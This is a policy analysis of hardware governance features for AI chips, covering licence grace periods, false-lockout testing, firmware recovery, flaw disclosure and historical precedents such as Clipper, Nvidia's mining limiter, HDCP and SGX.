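| Chromecast, a device for playing video on a television, March 2025 | A certificate expired after ten years | Second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio (Google gave no number) | Eight days for most devices, 11 for some |

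Microsoft had designed its check to fail open. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that if the servers were down, every copy of Windows counted as genuine. But the servers were running and gave wrong answers, because someone had accidentally installed unfinished code on them. Staff removed the code and fixed one of the two affected services within half an hour. They assumed the other was fixed too, and lacked the monitoring to see that it wasn't. One reader asked why Microsoft hadn't disconnected the servers, which would have made every copy pass.

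The Windows penalty was mild. Computers kept running but lost some visual effects and other extras, and they displayed a message that the copy was not genuine.

The PlayStation fault was in each console. According to PlayStation.Blog's *PSN Error Update* (2010), the date could jump back to 1 January 2000, and some games failed to start because they couldn't install their trophies (records of a player's achievements). The consoles recovered when their clocks moved past the non-existent 29 February. If a chip's clock jumped back ten years, the chip might reject a current licence as not yet valid.

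Google said two days after the Chromecast failure that it had found the cause, but its updates never named it. Users traced it to an intermediate certificate, which links a device's own certificate to the maker's top-level one. A chip whose own certificate never expires can still fail this way if another certificate in the chain expires. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) quotes the error message, which suggested outdated firmware. Many people then reset their devices to factory settings, which made things worse. Google had the other devices working by 17 March, but the reset ones needed a new version of its phone app, which reached everyone on 20 March.

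Owners of AI chips would be just as likely to try a restart, which in Petrie's design would erase the chip's remaining allowance.

### Choosing a grace period

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-delivered storage devices as a backup. If a licence lasts L days and the chip renews it every r days, the chip always has at least

L − r

days of permission in hand when the licence service fails. Fourteen-day licences renewed daily would leave 13 days, enough to outlast all three of the repairs above. In exchange, a smuggled chip could run for up to two weeks after the verifier stopped renewing its licence. That seems acceptable when training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took at least 54 days on thousands of chips.

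The grace period will work only if a refusal from the server leaves the current licence in force. Otherwise, mistaken refusals like those from Microsoft's server would stop every chip immediately. To end a licence early, the verifier should have to send a separate order signed by several parties.

The allowance also has to survive a restart. Suppose a power cut hits a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with 1,000 licence-checking circuits, the number Petrie uses in one calculation. If the restart resets every allowance to zero, the centre needs 100 million new licences before it can resume work. A server that signs 10,000 a second would take almost three hours. If the power cut also took down the network, the chips would have no grace period. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a simpler licensing scheme with secure memory that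 keeps its contents without power. A chip could store its allowance there, provided the owner couldn't restore an old copy.

For longer failures, the parties need a manual override, in the form of an emergency licence that a threshold of key holders can sign together. It should cover named chips for a fixed number of days, and every party should see a record of it. The key holders also have to be reachable at short notice. All three lockouts began between a Friday afternoon and a Sunday evening, US Pacific time, so a rehearsal on a weekday morning would be too easy a test.

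If chips have public keys built into their wiring, as in Petrie's design, destroying the matching licence-signing keys would permanently stop every chip, and no override would help. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the signing keys in several places. Before launch, the parties should prove that they can sign a licence from a backup alone.

### Why simultaneous lockouts matter most

A chip-day is one chip running for one day. If a feature causes one false lockout per million chip-days, a fleet of 100,000 chips will have one every ten days. AI chips already fail far more often than that for ordinary reasons.

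*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs (the type of chip most AI training uses). Lablup reports newer figures, as does *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's later systems.

| System | What the source reports | Rate per 10,000 chip-days |
|---|---|---|
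| Llama 3 | 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 4.7 |
| Later Meta training on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 2.9, if each server holds eight GPUs |
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 8.0 |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs | 6.1 |
| Assumed false lockouts | One per million chip-days | 0.01 |

The sources count slightly different things, and Lablup's 17 events are a small sample, but all the rates are about 300 to 800 times higher than the assumed rate of false lockouts. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a training run on about 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes. One extra restart every ten days would therefore take up less than 0.1% of the training time, as long as a spare chip was ready.

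A fault that stops every chip at once is far more serious. If each isolated lockout puts one chip out of use for a week, the fleet loses an average of 0.7 chip-days a day. A single fault that stops all 100,000 chips for one day loses as many chip-days as 390 years of isolated lockouts, and spare chips don't help because they stop too.

An average rate is therefore a poor specification by itself. The parties should also limit how much of a fleet one fault can stop, and for how long. Operators can reduce both by staggering certificate expiry dates and by trying new firmware or server code on 1% of chips first. These precautions would also help the verifier keep its customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that false positives push users towards ungoverned alternatives, and older chips without governance features will remain available for years.

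### The rule of three

Suppose false lockouts happen independently at an average rate of λ per chip-day. The chance of seeing none in n chip-days is

e^(−λn)

The probability of a test with no lockouts falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test with no lockouts would have been less than 5% likely, so the 3/n rule for location replies, usually called the rule of three, gives 95% confidence.

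To show that false lockouts occur less than once per million chip-days, testers need three million chip-days without one. A pilot on 100,000 chips would take at least 30 days to reach that total, while 1,000 chips would take more than eight years and 50 laboratory samples about 164 years.

If one lockout occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million chip-days, or 47 days on the full fleet. If two occur, it rises to 63 days. The parties should agree on these extensions before the test, because after a failure the manufacturer will be tempted to explain it away and keep the original deadline.

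The test is also stricter than it looks, because a feature whose true rate is exactly one lockout per million chip-days has a 5% chance of getting through three million chip-days without one. For a 90% chance, its true rate must be about one per 28 million.

However, the calculation assumes that chips fail independently, and the dangerous failures are not independent. All 100,000 chips go through the same 30 dates, so for a fault that stops them all together, the test provides only 30 days of evidence. By the rule of three, that shows only that such faults happen less than about once every ten days. Showing that they happen less than once in ten years would take 30 years. A pilot in June also would not reveal a fault triggered by 29 February, a certificate that expires in 2035 or a transistor that wears out in its fourth year.

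### Faults that take years to appear

AMD (2023) lists an erratum in which a processor core fails to wake from a deep sleep state about 1,044 days after its last reset. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note says the erratum affects the EPYC 7002 series of server processors, and a computer running Linux may show no obvious symptoms. AMD plans no fix. Owners can switch off the sleep state, or restart the computer before then to get another 1,044 days.

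The EPYC 7002 series went on sale in August 2019, so no customer's server could have reached 1,044 days before June 2022. A pilot shorter than that would have missed the fault however many servers it included, and a longer one would have missed it if its operators had restarted the machines for updates. Servers that a company starts on the same day would reach the limit at about the same time, although the exact time depends on their clock settings.

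Clock-advance tests can find some of these faults early. Testers set the clocks of the chip and a copy of the licence server forward and watch for failures. Stepping through every midnight in a ten-year life takes about 61 hours at one minute each. This test could have caught the PlayStation's false leap year. It could also have caught the Chromecast's expired certificate, but only if the testers had used the real certificates, since a test server often has newer ones. Listing every certificate's expiry date takes even less work.

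Changing the date would not have revealed AMD's fault, which depends on the time since the last reset. AMD doesn't give the underlying cause, but the timing suggests a counter that runs past a limit. Testers can set such a counter close to its limit if they know it exists and still have debug access to it. Changing the date also doesn't age a transistor or fill up a log that grows a little every day. Running chips hot for 1,000 hours imitates some of the wear. For the rest, the best precaution is to keep a few dozen chips running without a restart, starting months before customers get theirs. Those chips will reach any time limit first, which gives the manufacturer some warning.

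The ability to set the clock must be removed before the chips ship. An owner could turn the clock back to keep using an expired licence, and an intruder could turn it forward to make a valid one expire. Petrie's allowance avoids this problem on the chip because it counts operations rather than days.

### Provoked lockouts and false accusations

Any feature that can stop a chip gives an opponent a way to stop other people's chips. One of Petrie's design goals is to prevent anyone from using the circuits to block legitimate work, but some of the easiest ways to block it don't require touching the circuits.

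An opponent can cut a data centre's connection until its licences run out, or slow the connection to make a location report look wrong. At 150 kilometres per millisecond of delay, a 10-millisecond delay would make a compliant chip appear up to 1,500 kilometres farther away. The verifier should therefore treat a slow reply as missing evidence, never as proof that the chip has moved, and ask again by another route.

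Defences against tampering can cause lockouts too. Petrie suggests detectors that reset a circuit's allowance when they detect an attack through the supply voltage. A disturbance in the electricity grid might also trigger them, and it would reach every chip in the building at once. Testers should measure how large a voltage dip the detectors tolerate and compare it with the dips that data centres experience, and with the swings that occur when a large training run stops suddenly. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta already uses a system to smooth these swings.

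An owner who wants to get rid of a feature may also provoke a series of lockouts, blaming the manufacturer and asking for an override each time. Limiting the number of overrides would discourage this, as would requiring inspectors to examine any chip that needs a second override.

The damage from a false accusation can outlast the technical fault. After the 2007 Windows failure, a software consultant in Germany wrote that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his licence key, and that both were still angry with him days later. Between rival states, the verifier might see a locked chip as evidence of cheating, and the prover might see a fleet-wide lockout during a political crisis as sabotage.

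At one false lockout per million chip-days, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 36 a year. If the prover committed one real violation a year and the feature caught it, about 97% of the lockouts would still be false. A verifier who treated every lockout as a breach would soon lose credibility, but ignoring them would mean missing the real violation. A prover could also hide the theft of a few dozen chips a year among the expected faults.

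The agreement should therefore say how a lockout is investigated before either side makes an accusation. Some arms-control treaties have a standing commission where one side can raise a suspicious event in private and the other can explain it. For AI chips, the prover could have a fixed number of days to hand over the stopped chip and its signed log for examination by a laboratory that both sides accept. A fleet-wide lockout would need a faster procedure, with an emergency licence issued before the investigation. Inspectors should then check a random sample of the chips in person, because the prover could move some chips undetected during an outage that stops every location report.

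## Deciding to rely on the feature and recovering when a flaw is found

After the pilot, the parties have to decide whether to rely on the feature. It will almost certainly still contain undiscovered flaws, so they need both a clean record and a tested way to recover from a flaw.

### The conditions for release

A verifier can rely on a feature for reporting, by using its location replies or meter totals as evidence, or for enforcement, by letting it stop or slow a chip. Enforcement requires stronger evidence that the feature works.

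| Condition | Evidence | Needed for reporting | Also needed for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open errata | The full list for the shipping stepping, reviewed with the owner as the attacker | No known way to get a valid signature on a false statement | No known way to run without a licence or to lock out a compliant chip |
| Lock state | Inspections of shipped chips | A clean random sample of 300 | A clean sample from every production batch |
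| Key records | The signing device's log, compared with factory records | A real chip behind every certificate | Shared control of the licence-signing key, and a tested backup |
| Audit findings | A retest of the shipping stepping and firmware | No serious finding still open | Failed physical attacks by a laboratory that both sides accept |
| Pilot results | Logs from working data centres | An explanation for nearly every missing or wrong reply | Three million chip-days without a false lockout |
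| Recovery | A full rehearsal on the pilot chips | Old firmware fails the check after an update | No compliant chip stops during the update |

Reporting can start earlier than enforcement because a mistake in reporting leads only to an inquiry, and because reporting produces much of the pilot data needed for enforcement. But the lower standard for reporting makes sense only while the verifier keeps its other checks. If reports are going to replace inspections, the feature should first pass the physical attack tests too.

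Under a deadline, the parties will be tempted to call a condition "mostly met". They could instead allow written exceptions, each with a named person responsible and an expiry date. They should not allow an exception for the recovery rehearsal, because they will need the recovery process to work if an exception to another condition turns out to be a mistake.

### How Intel and AMD restore trust in a chip

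Intel and AMD already have a recovery process for servers that use attestation. Intel calls all the components that a chip's security depends on, including microcode and firmware, the trusted computing base (TCB), and it calls the repair a TCB recovery. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes the process for TDX, its technology for protecting virtual machines:

1. Intel publishes a fix and, in most cases, raises the version level that it expects chips to have.
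2. The server's operator installs the fix, often as new start-up firmware from the computer's maker, and restarts the machine.
3. If the fix changed the start-up firmware, the operator registers the machine with Intel again.
4. The operator downloads a new certificate, which lets the chip attest at the new level.
5. The verifier downloads new reference data showing which versions are current.
6. When the verifier checks an unpatched chip against the new data, the result is "out of date".

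AMD goes further in SEV-SNP, its counterpart to TDX, by making the signing key depend on the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how this works. Let s be the chip's root secret, v a version number from 0 to 255, and H a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The read-only boot code derives

k(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s)

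by hashing s a total of 255 − v times, and erases the values for higher versions. Firmware at version 24 gets a value that the boot code has hashed 231 times, and version 23 gets one hashed 232 times. Version 24 can therefore calculate version 23's value with one more hash, but version 23 would have to reverse a hash to pass as version 24. The full scheme repeats this for each layer of firmware.

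This protection is enough for reporting, but the old firmware still runs, so an enforcement feature also needs licences that require the new version.

Verifiers can't always tell from the version number alone whether a fix has been installed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a fix from late 2025 that is reported through a separate status bit. For one processor family, the update didn't change the boot loader's version number.

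### From disclosure to enforcement

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives these dates for its latest recoveries:

| Recovery | Public disclosure, when strict checking becomes available | Start of the same checks by default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A verifier can ask for the strict reference data on the first date, but one who accepts Intel's default waits a year for it. Intel explains elsewhere that immediate enforcement could cut off a large share of users, whose machines have not yet been updated. Intel also postponed its planned enforcement of a 2022 update because of partners' feedback and functional problems on some products.

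Intel aims for two recoveries a year, so they overlap. Between February and May 2026, the default data did not yet require the fixes from any of the three recoveries in the table. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on the company's forum, describes a new option that lets verifiers choose a recovery between the newest and the default. Downloaded reference data also stays valid for 30 days, so a verifier who downloaded it just before a change could accept old firmware for another month.

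A year between disclosure of a flaw and default enforcement is a long time for a treaty that limits AI training. Meta's model card for its largest Llama 3 model lists 30.84 million chip-hours of training, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips, so an owner with that many chips could complete four such runs in that time. The parties could apply strict checking to large clusters within weeks and give small owners longer.

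AMD's repair of EntrySign, the flaw in its microcode signatures, shows the earlier part of the process. AMD sent fixes for most of its affected server processors to computer makers in mid-December 2024 and published the flaw about seven weeks later, on 3 February 2025. It was still aiming to deliver fixes for two product lines in April and May.

Once a processor passes its end-of-servicing date, Intel stops assessing it for vulnerabilities, and the processor can no longer get a positive attestation result from the next recovery onward. A chip that needs a positive attestation result to renew its licence would then be locked out on a known date. The treaty should therefore specify how long the manufacturer must support each chip.

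### What a patch can't repair

Recovery depends on boot code that the attacker can't subvert and a device secret that the attacker doesn't have.

A flaw in read-only memory sometimes has a workaround. The EntrySign flaw was in the read-only code that loads microcode, but AMD could counter it with new microcode and make the fix visible in attestations. Shen and Qin found a worse case in AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. A flaw in the boot code let them run their own firmware, and weak protection of the fuses then let them recover the root secret. Anyone with that secret can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, including future ones, so raising the version number no longer helps.

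AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the boot-code attack a legacy problem that firmware has prevented since 2021. Shen and Qin report that AMD told them the second flaw needed no action because it depended on the first. That reasoning holds only if the newer firmware stays installed. The boot code doesn't block older releases, so an owner who wants to cheat can reinstall one.

If one chip's secret leaks, the verifier can revoke that chip's certificate, provided it knows about the leak. In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod points out that a thief could take a key from a processor months or years before a second-hand buyer installs it. A verifier therefore needs to know who has held each chip since it left the factory.

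Chips of the same design share physical weaknesses, such as fuses that a laboratory can read. Firmware can sometimes make an attack more expensive, but it can't change the circuits.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states might have to replace insecure AI chips. They give the example of replacing four million chips for $120 billion, based on an estimate of Nvidia's data-centre shipments in 2023 and a price of $30,000 per chip. At that price, replacing a fleet of 100,000 would cost $3 billion, not counting the new computers and lost work. The manufacturer would first need perhaps four to six months to respin the chip. The 100,000 replacements would then take up about nine days of production at the 2023 rate. Replacing four million chips would take four years if the manufacturer set aside a quarter of that production. Nvidia has grown quickly since 2023, so both production and the number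 of chips to replace would now be larger.

The parties could first replace the chips in the largest clusters, since those matter most to a limit on training, and keep using the rest under outside monitoring.

### Who learns of a flaw first

Normally, whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer, which prepares a fix and gives it to computer makers before telling the public. This can take months. For example, AMD (2026) published a bulletin in May that includes a fix computer makers had received the previous November. If rivals are relying on the feature, one side might use those months to cheat or spy while the other doesn't know about the flaw.

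A flaw that makes a meter read low helps the prover, while one that exposes the prover's data or lets an outsider stop the prover's chips helps the verifier. Neither side would want the other to learn of a flaw first, and the manufacturer is accountable to only one of the governments.

The treaty could require the manufacturer to notify both sides of a flaw at the same time, within a fixed number of days. The notice would list the affected steppings, the kind of false result the flaw allows and any temporary precautions, but leave out the technique for exploiting it. Even this would help a dishonest prover find the flaw, so inspectors should be ready to begin extra checks the same day.

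Withholding the details of a flaw only gains time. AMD briefly mentioned the EPYC boot-code flaw in a 2021 bulletin but gave no technical details. Shen and Qin, of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, worked out how to exploit it and told AMD in January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May and later thanked Shen for the coordinated disclosure. The case shows that researchers and companies in rival countries can cooperate in this way, but a state laboratory that found a way around a treaty would have much more reason to keep it secret.

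Intel publishes many of its errata but reserves some guidance for customers who have signed confidentiality agreements. A verifier needs the complete errata list for every stepping it has approved, because an unpublished bug might explain a suspicious result or allow a false one. If the manufacturer worries about revealing its design, a small technical group from both sides could hold the confidential entries.

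### Checks that cover the gap

While a feature is unreliable, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same chips. The table takes some of the options that Baker and colleagues describe and applies them to the features discussed here.

| Feature that has failed | Check that could stand in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location reports | Inspecting a random sample of chips that the verifier has tracked since manufacture | Chips can move between visits |
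| Computation meter | Measuring power use, and re-running random parts of the declared work on trusted chips | The prover might fake results or hide small amounts of work |
| Signed workload records | Network taps that sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Any feature | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence | Nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal, well-trained staff |

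Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around network taps and sensors until much more research is done. Both sides would also have to vet this equipment, since a tap could be used for spying. If a verifier orders the equipment only after a flaw is found, it will have little besides inspectors and human sources for some time. The parties should therefore install and test the replacement checks before they rely on the chip.

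None of these checks can stop a chip. If an enforcement feature fails, the checks may reveal a violation, but the parties then have to respond by political or legal means.

### Whether to use an imperfect feature early

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes both sides of this argument. It discusses the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, which would have required location checks within 180 days.

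Supporters say location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, even if some smugglers could evade them. The checks would also be fairly cheap. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and the network of timing servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Baker and colleagues also argue for beginning early, because pilots and red-teaming would help turn today's proposals into tested technologies.

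Critics object that major chip changes usually take two to three years from concept through validation, and that rushed signals could mislead. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply may mean nothing. A state that controls its own networks could fake replies. A feature can also lose the prover's trust before anyone uses it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The regulators cited claims by American experts that such chips could allow tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors.

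Much depends on what the verifier does with its other checks. Suppose inspections catch 60% of violations and an imperfect feature independently catches 50%. Together they catch 80%, because a violation has to escape both:

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8

If the verifier then halves its inspections, so that they catch only 30%, the total falls to 65%. If it stops inspecting, the total falls to 50%, which is lower than before it had the feature. Without inspections, the verifier would catch nothing from an owner who can defeat the feature.

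Using the feature early for reporting is reasonable as long as the other checks continue at full strength, but a government that has paid for the feature will want to save money on inspectors. To resist this, the parties could label the reports provisional and set a date on which the verifier must stop using them unless the feature has met the remaining conditions. Early use for enforcement is much harder to justify, because an untested lock can immediately stop honest owners from using their chips, and inspections don't reduce that harm.

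## The record of earlier chip features that were mandated or hurried

Nobody has yet rushed a governance feature onto an AI chip, so the best evidence about what rushing might do comes from older chip features that also restricted or monitored the chips' owners. Of the four that stand out, Intel's SGX had no obvious deadline, which makes it a useful comparison for the other three.

| Feature | Purpose | Time allowed | Outside review before release | Time until someone published a serious flaw |
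|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Encrypting phone calls so that the US government could still listen | Probably months, though the cipher dated from 1987 | None before the announcement, then five experts for about five weeks | 12 months |
| Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021 | Making graphics cards less attractive to cryptocurrency miners | Not disclosed | None disclosed | Less than a month |
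| HDCP, 2000 | Preventing people from copying video as it passes from a player to a screen | Not disclosed | None known | 15 months |
| Intel SGX, 2015 | Protecting a program's data from whoever controls the computer | At least two years after the first public papers | Researchers could read the papers | About three years, for theft of attestation keys |

### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government worried about criminals using it, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) "hurriedly" drew up an alternative. The government announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received a 128-bit field containing the call's key, encrypted so that the government could decrypt it. A checksum in the field was meant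 to stop users from sending a fake field.

The government then invited outside experts to examine Skipjack, the chip's secret cipher. Five accepted, including one from AT&T who was working on the product that used the chip, and they met for six days in June and July. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) saw no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher. But they said an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years, so they had mainly reviewed the NSA's own evaluation process. The NSA had also briefed them on the field that gave the government access, but they left it for a later report because parts of the key system were unfinished.

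Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Labs found a weakness in the part they had left for later. The NSA had given him a sample card with a similar chip and agreed that he could publish his results. In April 1994 he wrote that the checksum had only 16 bits, so a fake field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. In a reply that Ferguson forwarded to a mailing list (*NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, 1994), NIST accepted that someone could find a passing field in less than an hour. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a search that took half an hour would have taken nearly four years with a 32-bit checksum.

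NIST also explained why the checksum was so short. Industry had first opposed any checksum, then accepted one on the condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The call's key took 80 bits and the chip's serial number took 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The serial number had originally been 25 bits, but was lengthened to leave room for several manufacturers. Keeping it at 25 would have allowed a 23-bit checksum, and the attack would have taken 64 hours instead of half an hour. NIST said the designers had "fully understood" this kind of attack and thought 16 bits enough for telephones, since few callers would wait half an hour to be connected. NIST had a motive to say this after a front-page story in the *New York Times*, but the arithmetic is so simple that the NSA almost certainly knew about the weakness.

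Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system. Blaze thinks that his paper may have hastened the system's end, but that the system would have failed anyway. It needed a large database of keys, which would have tempted thieves, and it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, reported further attacks on the design. The NSA published the cipher itself in 1998, and nobody has since published a practical attack on the complete version.

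### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for restricting what a GPU's owner can do with it. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced the limiter a week before the RTX 3060 graphics card went on sale. The card's drivers would detect mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and cut the mining speed by about half. An Nvidia spokesman quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* said that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

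In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally removed the RTX 3060's cryptocurrency mining limit in some configurations by releasing a developer driver that still contained internal test code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, points out that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Miners therefore didn't need to break any cryptography, and they could keep using the driver indefinitely because it had no expiry date.

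The repair applied only to new cards. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that from mid-May, Nvidia shipped RTX 3060s that would not work with the faulty driver, probably because of a newly burned fuse. The old and new cards had the same label. NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* explains that the company also added the limiter to three other models, again only to newly made cards.

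Outsiders took longer to defeat the limiter than Nvidia had. The mining company NiceHash recovered 70% of full speed in August 2021 and all of it in May 2022, on nearly every model (both dates are from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022)). Tom's Hardware tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, which went from 77 million calculations a second to about 108 million (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). Soon afterwards, NiceHash also recovered 90% of the speed of two models with a newer version of the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Meanwhile, the hackers who had broken into Nvidia were demanding that it remove the limiter and claimed to be selling a bypass, according to Sims's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass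 algorithm*.

Some miners profited without fully defeating the limiter. It slowed only certain kinds of mining, so one program used the card's idle 30% to mine a second cryptocurrency. A governance feature that recognises and restricts one kind of AI workload would have a similar problem.

An unrestricted RTX 3060 earned a miner about $5 a day, so halving its mining speed cost the owner of 1,000 cards at least $2,500 a day, or roughly $900,000 a year. The repaired limiter withheld some of the cards' speed for about a year, even though miners had that much to gain by defeating it. That may have been useful to Nvidia, which was trying to get cards to gamers during a shortage, and prices were falling by May 2022 anyway. A treaty limit on AI training would have to last much longer, against owners with more money and more to gain.

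### HDCP

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* set out the first version in February 2000. In May 2001 a researcher posted a warning about a weakness in it, which Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues then analysed in detail in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*.

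A central authority gives each device a public key and a private key, and calculates the private key from a secret 40-by-40 table of numbers. The calculation is linear, so anyone with the keys of 40 suitably different devices can work out the whole table using school algebra. They can then produce valid keys for new devices, so blacklisting stolen keys achieves nothing. At the time, the authority was selling manufacturers 10,000 pairs of keys for $16,000, and Crosby and colleagues remarked that each sale gave away a large part of the secret table.

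The specification kept secret how the authority generated keys, but Crosby and colleagues proved that every method compatible with the published part was insecure. The danger had been known since the early 1980s, when Rolf Blom proposed a very similar scheme and immediately saw that users could pool their keys to break it.

In September 2010 someone posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel confirmed that it worked, according to CBS News' *Intel*. A news story forwarded in Forno's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real* (2010) says Intel believed that someone had calculated the key, not that an insider had leaked it. Crosby and colleagues had warned nine years earlier that the key could be calculated.

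The leak of HDCP's master key had little commercial effect. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP a "dead letter" as security but expected the big manufacturers to keep buying licences, because they had reason to fear lawsuits otherwise. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) notes that the second version of HDCP uses standard encryption. A verifier can't count on the threat of lawsuits to keep a broken governance feature in use, because it can't sue a rival state for copying a key.

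### SGX and confidential computing

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep its data in an encrypted area that even the operating system can't read, and prove by attestation that it is doing so. Intel described the design in research papers in 2013 and began selling processors with it in 2015. In 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that exploited the way processors run instructions ahead of time and could extract a machine's attestation keys. Plundervolt (2019) interfered with the processor's voltage from software, SGAxe (2020) took attestation keys again, and ÆPIC Leak (2022) exposed leftover data inside the processor. Intel issued new microcode after each attack.

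The 2025 attacks were different because patches couldn't remove their cause. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on an older generation of server processors with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the current type, and to Intel's newer server processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 and extracted keys from both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which followed SGX.

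The TEE.fail attack worked because identical data can look identical after encryption, so an observer can gradually learn what the encrypted values stand for. The original SGX protected only a small area of memory, with stronger safeguards. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technology then moved from PCs to servers, with major changes to the underlying design. Servers have far more memory to protect, and the older safeguards would have slowed them down.

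Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope, so AMD plans no mitigation, as it says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). That position is defensible for a cloud company's customers, who can reasonably expect guards and cameras around the servers. But the opponent of a governance feature owns the building, so guards and cameras there don't protect the feature.

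SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use the stolen attestation keys to compromise confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs. A protected GPU works with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, and a customer has to trust both. An owner could forge a statement from the main processor to make it look as if the GPU were working inside a protected system when it wasn't. The GPU's own key stays secret, and an H100 keeps its memory inside the chip package, where this sort of circuit board wouldn't fit. So this particular attack would affect a workload record that relies on the server's main processor, but not a meter that sits entirely on the AI chip.

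More flaws followed in 2026, when Shen and Qin recovered the root secret of an AMD server processor.

### Whether haste was the cause

Clipper is the only one of the four that someone close to the events describes as hurried, but its short checksum was a deliberate compromise. Another year of design work would presumably have faced the same 128-bit limit. The hurry probably did more harm to the review. The government announced the chip before any outsider had examined it, and the experts then had time to review the cipher but not the part that enforced the government's access. With more time, they might have objected to the checksum, but the NSA already knew about the weakness, so their objection might not have changed anything.

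HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that the circuit had to fit into 10,000 logic gates, the basic elements of a digital chip, while a secure design would have needed nearly 30,000. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP*, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that the people in charge almost certainly knew the design was weak and chose it anyway. He thinks they wanted some encryption, however weak, because a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, would let them sue anyone who bypassed it. Felten estimated that extra gates cost up to $100 per 10,000. A reader who designs chips replied that a million gates cost less than $50. At that price, the roughly 20,000 extra gates would have cost under a dollar.

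The best case for blaming haste is in the comments on Felten's posts. In a comment on Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), the lawyer Fred von Lohmann argued that because the law protected weak encryption as well as strong, it made sense for film companies to deploy something quickly. Another commenter, a senior engineer, blamed misunderstanding, writing that in his experience managers think a third of the gates will give a third of the security. An unsigned commenter, apparently Felten, replied that managers who put cost or time to market first usually don't care much about security.

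Felten's view fits the later history better. Hollywood's plans for HDCP hadn't changed five years after the flaw became public. If a shortage of time had been the problem, those five years would have been a chance to fix the flaw.

The same law also discouraged reviewers. The cryptographer Niels Ferguson found weaknesses in HDCP in 2001 but didn't publish them because of the law. A law requiring governance features should therefore protect the people who test them.

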